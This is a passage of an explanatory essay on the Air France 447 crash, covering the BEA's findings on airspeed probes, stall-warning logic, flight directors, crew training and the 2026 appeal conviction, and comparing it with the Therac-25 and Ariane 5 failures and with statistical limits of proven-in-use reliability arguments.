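By about 2:11:06 all the airspeed displays agreed, so the original fault had gone, but the computers stayed in alternate law. For more than half a minute the crew saw three consistent speeds and heard a stall warning. When the captain came back at 2:11:42, the monitoring pilot told him they had "tried everything". Nobody mentioned the stall warning or the shaking, then or later. The BEA thought that by 2:12 only a very determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

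### The software largely did what it was designed to do

No program crashed on flight 447, and the BEA found no software error like those in the Therac-25 or Ariane 5. When its investigators fed the pilots' recorded inputs into a simulation of the flight control computers, the simulated elevator and stabiliser positions matched the recorded ones up to the end of the flight. The computers switched to alternate law as Airbus had designed them to do after a sudden drop in measured speed. Whenever the stall warning sounded, the angle of attack was above the warning threshold.

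The hardware that failed, the probes, had met requirements stricter than the certification standards. The BEA explained that clouds with very large amounts of ice crystals can create conditions beyond those for which a probe has qualified.

Although the automation worked as designed, its specification may not have given two surprised pilots what they needed at night, in cloud and with unreliable airspeed readings. The BEA's criticisms of the cockpit mostly concern functions that worked as Airbus intended.

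### No message named the first fault

The A330's central screen, the ECAM, lists faults and often the actions to take. Pilots learn to control the flight path before reading the screen. On flight 447 it showed that the autopilot and autothrust were off, that the aeroplane was in alternate law and that protections were lost. These were all consequences of the computers rejecting airspeed readings that disagreed, but no message reported the disagreement or the rejection.

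Yet the computers had this information, because the check that triggered alternate law is designed to detect the blockage of several Pitot probes. The aeroplane also sent 24 maintenance messages by satellite in its last minutes. By 5 June, investigators had established from the automatic messages that the measured speeds were inconsistent, according to the BEA's web page of press releases, *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*. People on the ground could therefore learn the nature of the first fault without the flight recorders, while the crew had to work it out because the ECAM did not display it.

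The screen had room for seven lines, and new messages kept changing what appeared there. One message gave a maximum speed, 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but none gave a minimum. The BEA thought this might have suggested to the pilots that flying too fast was the main danger.

A clear message might still not have saved the flight, because the pilots noticed the loss of airspeed without one. The monitoring pilot announced it 11 seconds after the disconnection, and his colleague agreed. But neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which would have had them switch off the automatic aids and set a suitable pitch and thrust. A message could have named that procedure and spared the monitoring pilot from reading through the list while the aeroplane climbed.

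He then tried to help by switching the right-hand display to another source of air data. The original source was just recovering and the new one was still wrong, so he probably prolonged the false reading in front of the pilot who was flying.

The sounds in the cockpit were also unclear. A chord that signals a departure from the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. At 2:10:47 somebody pressed the lit "master caution" button, perhaps to stop the noise, but the button that would have silenced the chord was the unlit "master warning" button beside it.

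### Flight director bars that came back with a new target

A flight director is a pair of green bars in the middle of each pilot's main display. The horizontal bar shows whether to raise or lower the nose, and the vertical bar shows which way to roll. When the bars form a centred cross, the aeroplane is on the path the computers have calculated.

The bars need at least two valid sources of air data. When these failed, the bars disappeared but stayed switched on, so they came back automatically about a second after two sources agreed again. The autopilot and autothrust, in contrast, stay off until a pilot presses a button. From the recordings and the computers' memories, the BEA reconstructed what the bars were calculating:

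- Until 2:10:08, and again from 2:10:17 to 2:10:21, they pointed to the cruising altitude.
- From 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 their target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute.
- At 2:10:42, for a second, and then from 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, it was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute.

The figure of 6,000 is close to the aeroplane's rate of climb at the time, so the computers seem to have taken that rate as the new target. The only sign of the change was a short label at the top of the display, which neither pilot read out. A pilot who thought the bars were still guiding him back to 35,000 feet would have followed them upwards.

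For 49 of the 54 seconds of continuous stall warning, the displays indicated that the pilots should climb when the aeroplane needed to descend. The BEA thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow the horizontal bar. It noted that bars look more believable when they disappear and come back, because their return implies that they are valid again, and it questioned whether they should return automatically.

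The pilot flying had already pulled the nose up before the flight director bars showed any climb target, so the bars did not cause the first and most damaging climb. When the target first changed to 6,000 feet per minute, the nose was too high even for that climb, so the bar initially indicated nose down. He was making nose-down inputs at that moment.

### The stall warning that stopped when the stall got worse

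The stall warning is a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a cricket sound. It sounds when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading passes a threshold, which is lower at high Mach numbers because the wing stalls at a smaller angle.

This made the first warnings misleadingly short. The pilot flying had raised the nose enough that, with correct Mach numbers, the warning would have continued until about 2:10:15 and sounded again from 2:10:17 to 2:10:19. But by then ice had probably blocked all three probes. The false low Mach numbers raised the threshold to about 10°, and the warning stopped. The crew heard only two brief warnings, which were easy to dismiss as false alarms.

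Under a second rule, which mattered later, the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, so the stall warning cannot sound. The small vanes that measure the angle need enough airflow to give reliable readings, and without the rule they could set off false warnings.

The rule works as long as a low reading means that little air is flowing past the aeroplane. In a deep stall, the reading can be low even when air is flowing past quickly, because the air comes from steeply below and a forward-facing probe measures it badly. When the recording ended, flight 447 was moving forward at 107 knots and descending at 108, a combined speed of about 150 knots (√(107² + 108²) ≈ 152).

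From about 2:11:45 the warning therefore responded in reverse:

1. With the nose held up, the measured speeds fall below 60 knots and the warning is silent.
2. The pilot lowers the nose, which is the right thing to do. The angle of attack decreases and at least one reading becomes valid again.
3. The angle is still above 35°, far beyond the threshold, so the warning sounds.
4. The pilot raises the nose, the readings become invalid and the warning stops.

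The stall warning came back ten times. According to the BEA, the pilot flying responded at least twice by raising the nose. We cannot tell whether he had learnt to associate lowering the nose with the warning, but anyone experimenting to see what helped would have wrongly concluded that they should raise the nose.

This logic caused a dispute during the investigation. In August 2011 the press reported that investigators had removed a recommendation about the stall warning from a draft report. The BEA replied that the recommendation was premature because specialists in human behaviour had yet to study the question. It added that the aeroplane had reached an angle of attack that test flights never encounter and that nobody had considered. It also pointed out that the warning had first sounded continuously for 54 seconds without any suitable response.

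The 60-knot rule did not silence the stall warning until the aeroplane was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, so it cannot explain why the crew stalled or why they did nothing about it in the first 54 seconds. It probably hindered the captain, who walked in just as the warning stopped. The final report suggested that a permanently active stall warning might be useful, but judged that it was doubtless already too late to recover flight 447.

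### Separate sidesticks and a hidden angle

The A330's two sidesticks move independently, unlike the linked control columns on many airliners, which let each pilot see and feel what the other is doing. The monitoring pilot could not easily see how far back his colleague was holding the stick, because it was night and the stick was on the far side of his colleague's seat.

At 2:11:37 the pilot in the left seat pressed the button that gives one stick priority and announced "controls to the left". His colleague took priority back almost at once without a word. At about 2:13:47, both men were moving their sticks at the same time.

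Linked control columns would have made the flying pilot's persistent pulling obvious, which might have mattered most after the stall began. They would have helped less in the first half-minute, when the monitoring pilot could already see the climb on his instruments and told his colleague to descend. The BEA judged his instructions imprecise but sufficient for the immediate problem.

No instrument showed the angle of attack. In alternate law, a red and black strip on the speed display normally marks the speed at which the stall warning will sound. The computers cannot draw this strip after they have rejected the airspeed sources, so it was missing on flight 447. A red light came on with the warning, but it also comes on in many other emergencies, so the crew could identify the stall only from the warning sound and the shaking.

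The BEA thought a display of the angle of attack or the aeroplane's energy would probably help pilots understand the warning. On flight 447, an angle-of-attack display could have shown the angle rising from 6° to over 40° during the 54 seconds. After that, it would have gone blank each time the warning stopped, unless Airbus had also changed the 60-knot rule.

### What the recordings cannot show

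The flight recorder stored about 1,300 measurements, and the voice recorder captured the alarms and conversation. Together they establish how the aeroplane moved, how the pilots used the controls and what they said. Some of what the pilots saw is less certain. The flight recorder did not store the speed on the right-hand display, so investigators worked out two possible histories of icing in the probe that supplied it, and could not choose between them. They also reconstructed the list of fault messages, assuming that nobody had cleared any. The icing itself is also inferred, though the inference is strong and the BEA calls it likely.

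The pilots' reasons are much less certain, because they hardly explained themselves. The pilot flying may have first pulled back on the stick because he was startled and trying to regain height, as the autopilot had disconnected without warning and the false altitude reading had dropped by about 300 feet. The BEA found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. Its possible explanations included that he was absorbed in levelling the wings, was acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, or was too overloaded to notice. It ruled out an awkward seating position with reasonable certainty, since his seat suited his build.

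He may also have thought the aeroplane was flying too fast. He reduced thrust just before the continuous stall warning began, later said "I have the impression we have speed", and then set the engines to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes. An arrow on his display that shows the predicted speed ten seconds ahead may have contributed to this belief. When a probe cleared and the speed reading jumped back up, the arrow could show a strong acceleration that was not happening.

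But he also selected full thrust when the stall warning began, which makes no sense as a response to excessive speed. It fits how pilots were trained to respond to a stall warning at low altitude, with full thrust and the nose well up. The BEA concluded that he had mixed responses to two opposite problems. It could not determine whether he heard the warning and disbelieved it, as crews in earlier incidents had done, or never noticed it.

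## Air France 447: pilots, design and training in the dispute over the cause

Before Flight 447, other A330 crews had lost their airspeed readings in high cloud and kept control. Their flights are the nearest thing to a test of the rival explanations for the crash, because they show what pilots with broadly similar training did on similar aircraft.

### Crews who met the same fault

The BEA studied 13 other cases of false speed readings, from five airlines, on A330s and the closely related A340. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. Some of these crews had false readings for longer than the pilots of flight 447, where ice falsified each display for about a minute at most. In one case, a speed reading stayed wrong for 3 minutes and 20 seconds without a break. The crews kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, apart from some who chose to descend.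 Five did so after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet.

Yet the BEA found no sign that any of these crews had followed the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which the crew of flight 447 did not call for either. Two crews suspected the angle-of-attack readings instead, and two others thought the speeds were wrong rather than "unreliable". In a separate comparison of 17 crews' accounts, some pilots said they hadn't used the procedure because they were sure the speeds were false. Many also thought the stall warning did not fit the situation.

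The closest precedent was a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM on 12 November 2003, when ice blocked at least two of an A330's probes at 36,000 feet. As the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13° and the angle of attack 10°. When the stall warning sounded, the crew pushed the nose down hard, and over four minutes their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The crew of flight 447 also pulled up too far but did not respond correctly to the stall warning.

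### A risk the industry thought it had covered

Aircraft makers classify failures as minor, major, critical or catastrophic, and each class has an acceptable probability. Airbus classified a sudden drop in several airspeed readings as major, reasoning that crews had a procedure for it and were trained to use it.

Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 such incidents in cruise, nine of them in 2008. Each time, Airbus concluded that the systems had worked as designed and kept the classification, so under the approved rules it did not have to notify EASA, the European aviation safety regulator. EASA learned of two cases in September 2008 only because the head of another airline, Air Caraïbes, had written to the French authorities. That December, Airbus presented 17 cases dating back to 2003 and said that the aircraft remained airworthy. On 30 March 2009, EASA confirmed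 the classification and decided not to make airlines change their probes.

None of these incidents had ended in a crash, but that was weaker evidence than it looked. If each had a chance p of ending in a crash, the probability of 17 safe outcomes in a row would be

(1 − p)^17

which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 0.16. On outcomes alone, Airbus and EASA could not rule out at the usual 95 per cent confidence level that about one such failure in six would destroy an aircraft. The true risk was probably much lower, not least because crews did not report every case. But what the pilots had done was more informative than the fact that they had survived. The classification depended on crews using the procedure, and the BEA found that the industry's system for learning from incidents had failed to notice that they repeatedly didn't.

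Air France also had plenty of warning. Its A330 and A340 captains filed nine reports of unreliable airspeed between May 2008 and March 2009, and seven of them mentioned a stall warning. Two captains remarked on how destabilising the failure could be. Safety staff interviewed most of the pilots who filed reports, and their accounts did not suggest an immediate danger. In November 2008 Air France sent its pilots a note about the incidents without repeating the procedure or explaining when to use it. After the crash, the airline found six more incidents in its flight data.

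### The probes that arrived six days before the crash

In 2001, after A330s had lost airspeed readings, the French authorities ordered airlines to replace the original airspeed probes with one of two newer models. Flight 447 carried one of these, the Thales C16195AA. An AP investigation found that Airbus had known since at least 2002 about problems with this type of probe.

In September 2007 Airbus recommended a newer Thales probe, the C16195BA, and said it performed better in heavy rain and severe icing. Air France decided to fit it only when an old probe failed. After incidents began on its own aircraft, the airline asked Airbus whether the new model would help. Airbus replied that it was unlikely to do better with ice crystals, and in November 2008 dropped the claim about icing from its recommendation. In February 2009 Thales tested both models in a wind tunnel and found that the new one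 performed better in ice. In April Air France decided to replace the probes on its whole A330 and A340 fleet. The first batch arrived on 26 May, and mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 left Rio with the old probes.

Replacing the probes sooner might have prevented the crash, but this is far from certain. When EASA banned the old model after the accident, it also allowed at most one of the newer Thales probes on each aircraft, evidently because it did not trust three of them together.

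### What the pilots had practised

All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous 15 months, the pilot flying four months before the crash. But the exercise started shortly after take-off, in normal law and without any alarms. On flight 447 the readings failed at 35,000 feet, the aeroplane went into alternate law and several alarms sounded. Air France pilots also told the BEA that the exercise involved little or no surprise, because they knew what was coming. The airline and Airbus defended the scenario by arguing that nobody can train for every phase of flight and that a failure near the ground is the most critical.

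The copilots had even less experience of stalls in a large jet. They had practised the approach to a stall in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the A320. Those sessions were set at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before the stall warning is much wider than at high altitude. They had not practised flying by hand at high altitude. A simulator could not have shown them a fully developed stall realistically, because its data covered only conditions that test pilots had flown. An Airbus training manual described practice in recovering from unusual attitudes as superfluous, because the aeroplane had protections. That reasoning holds in normal law, but flight 447 lost its stall protection when the airspeed readings failed.

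Air France and Airbus both knew of the general problem. In 2006 an internal Air France report described the flying skills of some long-haul pilots as weak. At a training conference for airlines in December 2008, Airbus covered frozen probes, high-altitude stalls and the need to contain the startle effect. It is difficult to see why neither company combined these elements in a compulsory exercise before the crash.

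### The case that the crew caused the crash

Air France and Airbus have consistently blamed pilot error, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), and good evidence supports them. The aeroplane would have stayed near its altitude if the pilot flying had left the stick alone. The pilot monitoring announced the loss of airspeed readings within seconds, and the pilot flying had practised the procedure for it. Lowering the nose in a stall is among the first things a pilot learns, yet this crew heard 54 seconds of continuous stall warning without responding adequately.

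The other crews' experience strengthens this argument. Many must have had the same gaps in their training, and in the 13 cases the BEA studied, the crews kept control without using the procedure. A weakness they shared with the crew of flight 447 cannot by itself explain why only that flight crashed. After the accident, EASA's test pilots tested multiple probe blockages in an Airbus simulator and again rated the failure as major.

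But the procedure was a weaker safeguard than it appeared on paper. In September 2008 Airbus told Air France that the immediate actions, which pilots learn by heart, were for situations in which safety was at risk, and that cruise was not one of them. Pilots in cruise were to use the longer checklist instead. In Air France's version, a crew that skipped the immediate actions got no reminder to switch off the automatic systems, including the flight directors, which later displayed climb commands to the pilots of flight 447. The EASA test has a similar weakness, since test pilots who know which failure they are assessing cannot be surprised by it. The BEA concluded that the assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind the "major" rating did not hold on flight 447.

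The crew's actions therefore explain why this flight ended differently from the others, but they do not show that the system was safe enough. If enough crews face the same surprise, some will pull up too far, as the TAM pilots did, and eventually one may fail to correct the mistake.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task partly because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people to deal with whatever the machine cannot handle. The operator spends most of the time watching equipment that works, and loses skill through lack of practice. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and the task requires more skill than usual. Very reliable automation may therefore require more training, because its users get so little practice on the job.

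Flight 447 fits this description well. The autopilot normally flies an airliner in cruise, but on this flight it disconnected, and the pilots had to fly manually with unreliable airspeed readings, changed handling and a small margin above a stall. The BEA made much the same point, writing that training did not make up for the lack of manual flying at high altitude.

Lost practice cannot be the whole explanation. On 1 December 1974, a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 took off from New York without its probe heaters on. Ice blocked the probes, the displays showed a speed far above the actual speed, and an overspeed warning sounded. The pilots then mistook the stall warning for the shaking that comes with excessive speed. They tried to slow down, stalled and crashed. The 727 had far less automation than the A330, but its crew misread a stall warning in a similar way. The pilots in the 13 cases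 also presumably had little more practice at high altitude than the crew of flight 447. Bainbridge's argument is better at explaining why airline pilots as a group were poorly prepared than why the crew of flight 447 lost control.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses Air France 447 as one example of what she calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

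Although the BEA's inquiry avoids blame, a reader who stops at its list of the events that led to the accident could easily conclude that the pilots were at fault. Five of the six events concern what the crew did or failed to do. The explanatory factors come afterwards, and they include poor learning from earlier incidents, missing training and the lack of a clear display of the fault. The BEA also warned that other crews might well ignore brief stall warnings like the first two on flight 447. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), on systems safety, likewise argues that an accident may have no single root cause such as operator error.

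Elish's idea fits the crash only in part. The crew lacked clear information more than control, since the control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded throughout the flight, and the blame did not stay with the pilots. The idea also concerns how people assign blame, so it cannot settle what caused the crash.

### Two courts, two views of the causal chain

In April 2023 the Paris criminal court acquitted Air France and Airbus because it found no certain causal link between their negligence and the crash, but it held them civilly liable. The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges. They then appealed the acquittals, and on 26 November 2025 they asked the appeal court for convictions (Bir, 2026).

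On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. According to AFP, the court held that Airbus had underestimated how serious the probe failures were and had not properly informed the airlines' crews, and that Air France had failed to give its pilots the training and information they needed.

Boursorama reported that the appeal judges thought the crash could be understood only as a "dynamic process" resulting from accumulated faults by both companies. In their view, the pilots' mistakes did not break the causal chain, because the companies had left them unprepared for the situation they faced. The presiding judge called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen" and said the companies could have avoided it by grasping how serious the failure was.

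The two courts could disagree about much the same facts if one considered the faults separately and the other considered them together. Suppose that better training, clearer information and earlier action on the probes would each have had an even chance of preventing the crash. A court that examines each omission separately will be unsure whether any one of them caused the crash. But if the chances were independent, all three measures together would have had a seven in eight chance of preventing it (1 − 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2), so a court that considers the omissions together will have much less doubt. Some doubt would remain, which leaves the companies an argument, but the appeal court's approach seems better suited to a failure in which every safeguard relied on another one working.

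The court's verdict on the pilots is harder to defend. The judges did not rule out errors by the crew, yet the presiding judge said that "nothing can be held against them", and the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This may be reasonable as a finding of legal responsibility, but it is incomplete as an account of causation because it leaves out the other crews, who kept control after the same failure.

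Airbus's lawyer said the ruling had nothing to do with justice, the law or safety. Air France said that it regretted the decision and that the courts had twice ruled out its criminal liability, according to Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris*. Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, which reviews how judges applied the law and does not retry the facts. There appear to be no reports yet of a ruling by that court.

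### Why an inquiry and a court ask different questions

The BEA investigates only to improve safety, and under European law its recommendations create no presumption of blame or liability. It can therefore recommend a change whenever it sees a risk worth reducing. For example, it asked EASA to review the 60-knot rule for the stall warning, although it doubted that a different rule would have saved flight 447. A criminal court must decide whether a particular defendant committed a fault that helped cause these deaths. Convicting someone requires much stronger proof than should be needed to recommend a safety improvement.

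Keeping the two apart also helps safety investigators, who depend on people reporting their own mistakes. People are less likely to do so if they fear punishment. Under an agreement with staff bodies dating from 1974, Air France restricts when analysts may identify a crew from flight data and does not use the data to monitor individual pilots. But an inquiry that assigns no blame cannot give families a judgment on who was responsible, and the families of flight 447's victims did not get one until 2026, 17 years after the crash.

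### What changed after the crash

The main certification standard for probes covered droplets of supercooled water, which stays liquid below freezing, up to 30,000 feet and down to −40 °C. All 13 cases the BEA studied happened above that altitude, and 12 of them in air colder than −40 °C. Airbus had added its own tests with ice crystals, but scientists knew too little about the size and density of real crystals, and no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition. Air France had replaced all its old Thales probes by 11 June 2009, and by February 2010 its A330s and A340s carried only probes from another maker, Goodrich. EASA tightened the probe standard in October 2009. In March 2011 it proposed certification rules that included ice crystals, and it applied similar conditions to new aircraft types while it worked on the rules.

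In the summer of 2009, Air France also introduced a simulator session in which pilots practised losing their airspeed readings in cruise, flying at high altitude in alternate law and responding to a stall warning. The BEA asked EASA to make regular practice in stall recovery compulsory, including at high altitude, and to build surprise into training. In December 2010, EASA told crews who had lost their airspeed readings not to re-engage the autopilot until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds. In two of the 13 cases, crews had re-engaged it when two speeds agreed but were both wrong. AP reported that by 2026 the crash had led to changes in the rules for airspeed sensors and in pilot training.

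The BEA's recommendations on flight recorders came from difficulties in its own investigation. While the recorders were still missing, it asked regulators to require locator beacons that transmit for 90 days. Once search teams had recovered them, 23 months after the crash, it called for aircraft to transmit data automatically when they get into trouble over the sea. It also wanted recorders to store what the right-hand pilot sees, including the flight director bars, which investigators had to reconstruct. Investigators had asked repeatedly over ten years for a camera that films the whole instrument panel, with little progress. The BEA repeated that request, and this time also called for very strict rules to keep the recordings confidential.

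## What the three accidents have in common and where they differ

The repairs after the three accidents differed because the faults lay in different places. AECL added hardware interlocks to the Therac-25, and the Ariane programme changed its specifications and tests. After Air France 447, regulators and airlines changed probes, training and flight recorders.

| | Therac-25 | Ariane 5 | Air France 447 |
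|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption that failed | The software has no dangerous errors, so it can replace hardware interlocks | BH will fit into 16 bits, and a unit that reports an error has broken hardware | Crews who lose their airspeed readings will recognise the problem and follow the procedure |
| Where it was written down | In the 1983 safety analysis, which left out programming errors | In project documents, but not in the code or the unit's specification | In the "major" classification, which Airbus and EASA both knew |
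| Safeguard removed or defeated | AECL removed the Therac-20's independent circuits and interlocks | The back-up unit ran the same software and stopped first | Ice blocked several probes at once, and the stall protection went with the airspeed data |
| What the operators could see | "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading that was far too low | No crew; the main computer received a diagnostic pattern and treated it as flight data | The consequences of the fault but not the fault itself, and a stall warning that stopped as the stall got worse |
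| Earlier warnings | Injured patients from June 1985; blown fuses on a Therac-20, which nobody connected with the problem | None in flight; an analysis had listed BH among seven risky variables | 16 incidents reported to Airbus from 2005 to March 2009 |

In all three cases, a safeguard depended on the thing that went wrong. The Therac-25's program set up the beam and was also supposed to check it. Ariane 5's back-up unit had the same design fault as the active one. The A330's computers needed airspeed readings to protect the aeroplane from a stall, so ice in the probes both caused the emergency and removed the protection. According to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the Ariane board wanted the programme to reconsider which components were critical, taking software into account and looking especially for single points of failure.

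The three accidents had different origins. The Therac-25 had coding errors, and its design did not prevent them from killing patients. Ariane 5's guidance software followed its specification, which was wrong for the new rocket. On Air France 447, the automation mostly worked as Airbus intended, and the problem was in how the crew and the automation interacted.

The time available to respond also differed greatly. AECL had months between overdoses to investigate. The pilots of flight 447 had about four minutes. Ariane 5 began to break up about two seconds after its guidance units stopped, and because this was the rocket's first flight, there were no earlier incidents for a reporting system to record.

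### Which remedy would have helped

Better code would have made the most difference to the Therac-25. Without the two known software errors, the Tyler accidents and the second Yakima accident would not have happened, but it is not known whether the other three would have. Protecting the BH conversion would have saved Ariane 5, but the specification did not require it, so following the specification more closely would not have helped. Better code would not have helped flight 447. Simulated control computers moved the control surfaces just as the flight recorder showed, which suggests that the real ones worked as designed.

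Better requirements would probably have saved Ariane 5. If the specification had included the rocket's trajectory, the supplier would have had a reason to test the unit against it. On the Therac-25, a requirement for a hardware check independent of the computer would have protected patients from errors that nobody had found. The benefit is less certain for flight 447, because a clearer fault message and flight directors that stayed off might still not have stopped the first climb.

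A better interface and better training would have helped most on flight 447. They could also have prevented some of the Therac-25's repeat doses, though not the first burst, but they would not have helped Ariane 5.

The closest thing to a common remedy is a safeguard that does not share the weakness of the system it protects. The Therac-20's protective circuits show how well this can work. Guidance units of different designs on Ariane 5, or an angle-of-attack display on flight 447, would have come closer to this kind of safeguard, though neither would have been fully independent.

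### Three classes of failed assumption

De Florio (2016), in *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance*, sorts failed assumptions into three classes, which he derived from the Therac-25 and Ariane 5:

- In the Horning syndrome, the surroundings do something that the designers never anticipated. The name comes from James Horning, who called this the most often overlooked risk in software engineering.
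- In the Hidden Intelligence syndrome, designers conceal or discard important knowledge to keep a system's complexity out of sight.
- In the Boulding syndrome, a system knows too little about its surroundings to notice that they have changed. Kenneth Boulding had ranked systems by their complexity, with clockworks and thermostats near the bottom.

De Florio puts Ariane 5 in the first two classes because the new rocket flew faster than the software's designers had allowed for, and nothing in the code recorded the limit. The accident arguably belongs in the Boulding class too. The guidance unit relied on a timer to stop the alignment function, even though it measured acceleration and so had the information to detect lift-off.

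He puts the Therac-25 in all three. To make it a Horning case, he treats the hardware as the software's surroundings, which changed when AECL removed the interlocks. On the Therac-20, those interlocks had also hidden the software's errors, so that machine's good record made the program look sound. The Therac-25 also had no self-tests to check that the protection its software relied on was there. This explanation works well for the Tyler error, which was in both machines, but less well for the Yakima error. A safety check that switches itself off on every 256th pass is a mistake, and no change of surroundings is needed to explain it.

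De Florio does not discuss Air France 447, but parts of the accident fit the same categories. The designers had not fully anticipated the ice crystals or the deep stall. The stall-warning logic also could not distinguish a deep stall from a real lack of airflow, which makes it a Boulding case. Hidden Intelligence fits only loosely, because the missing airspeed message kept information from the pilots, whereas De Florio is concerned with knowledge that later engineers need.

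The most important assumption about flight 447, that crews would follow the procedure, fits none of the classes. It concerned people, it was in plain view, and repeated incidents contradicted it. AECL similarly kept trusting its software after the first overdoses. The classes explain how a design can stop matching its surroundings, but not why an organisation keeps trusting the design despite evidence against it.

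De Florio proposes keeping assumptions open and settling them late, even while the program is running. For example, some memory chips mostly lose single bits, while others can lose all their data at once. A program could include a method of using memory for each type and choose one after identifying the chips in the machine. This approach also needs a useful response for when an assumption fails. Ariane 5's processor detected that BH no longer fitted, but the engineers had given it no response except to shut down.

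### What trouble-free use proves

Before each accident, people drew confidence from past use. The reasoning that applied to the 17 airspeed incidents before flight 447 shows how much confidence a clean record justifies. If n uses are independent and each has the same chance p of failing, the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which n clean uses would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

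(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Tim Furniss reported for FlightGlobal that Ariane 5's guidance unit had already flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. The bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/57) ≈ 0.051

or about 5 per cent. His count may include a launch or two from the weeks after flight 501, and it leaves out the few Ariane 4 launches that failed for other reasons, but correcting for either would change the result by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Even on Ariane 4, then, the flight record alone could not rule out a unit that would lose one rocket in 20. The unit was almost certainly much better than that, but only an analysis of the software could have shown it.

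The same formula works for hours of operation. If the Therac-25's 2,700 hours of use had all been free of failures, the bound would be

3 / 2,700 ≈ 0.0011

failures per hour, or about one every 900 hours. AECL's safety analysis gave a probability of 10^-11 that the computer would select the wrong energy. If that means per hour, the bound is about 100 million times higher than the claim. To support the claim from use alone, AECL would have needed 300 billion hours without a failure, or about 34 million years. Reading the figure as a probability per treatment would barely narrow the gap. The 2,700 hours may not have been free of failures either, since they came from real use of a machine that injured people.

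In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) imagine someone making such an argument for the Therac-25 on 2 June 1985, the day before the first known overdose. They assume that the machines gave about 100,000 treatments in all, half of them by that date. With 50,000 treatments and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6 in 100,000, which matches the six overdoses in 100,000 treatments. The usage figures are guesses, but they show that a failure-free record of this length was still compatible with the accidents that followed.

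Some standards accept surprisingly little past use as evidence. Schäbe and Braband quote a European railway standard that recommends a million hours of operation, along with other evidence, for its two highest safety levels. A million hours without a failure gives an upper bound of 3 × 10^-6 failures per hour. The highest level normally requires a rate below 10^-8, which is 300 times lower.

### When conditions change

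These bounds apply only if future use resembles past use. Schäbe and Braband require similar surroundings, an unchanged product and complete records of both failures and time in use for the argument to be valid. They usually treat even a bug fix as creating a different product. The Therac-25 would not have met the requirement for complete records, because an overdose could look like an underdose and hospitals did not have to report injuries. Ariane 5's surroundings were not similar enough to Ariane 4's, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the guidance unit.

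A small extension of the formula shows how quickly the evidence loses its value. Suppose that a share s of future use takes place under new conditions. The clean record reveals nothing about those conditions, so in the worst case the system always fails there. The bound on the overall failure rate becomes

(1 − s) × 3/n + s

After 57 clean flights, the bound rises from about 5 per cent to about 15 per cent if just 10 per cent of future flights involve new conditions. Every Ariane 5 flight would have had the new trajectory, so s = 1 and the bound is 100 per cent, which means that the clean record gives no assurance. The actual risk was close to this worst case, since BH would have overflowed on any normal flight.

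Operating conditions can also change when the machine does not. At Tyler, two years of safe treatments by slower typists would have been poor evidence that the Therac-25 was safe with faster typists.

Relying on past use only when the old and new systems are similar enough requires a way to judge similarity. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that no convincing measure of it exists for software. They asked, for example, whether an automatic landing system is similar to a fly-by-wire control system, and how similar. Ariane 5 makes the problem look even harder, because the software was practically identical to Ariane 4's and comparing the two programs would have been falsely reassuring.

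### How far testing can go

Littlewood and Strigini did not think that the aviation industry's target of 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour was excessive. For one critical system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, it still leaves about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. The difficulty is in showing that a system meets the target. They calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a system, and sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure, should give it a probability of

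t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. To have an even chance of another billion hours, the observer must already have seen a billion.

Finding and fixing errors during testing brings diminishing returns because the errors that show up often are found first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the errors each appeared only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

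Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month, tested at ten inputs a second, would need only 16 days of testing. But a flight control system already processes about ten inputs a second in normal use, so its tests can't be sped up this way.

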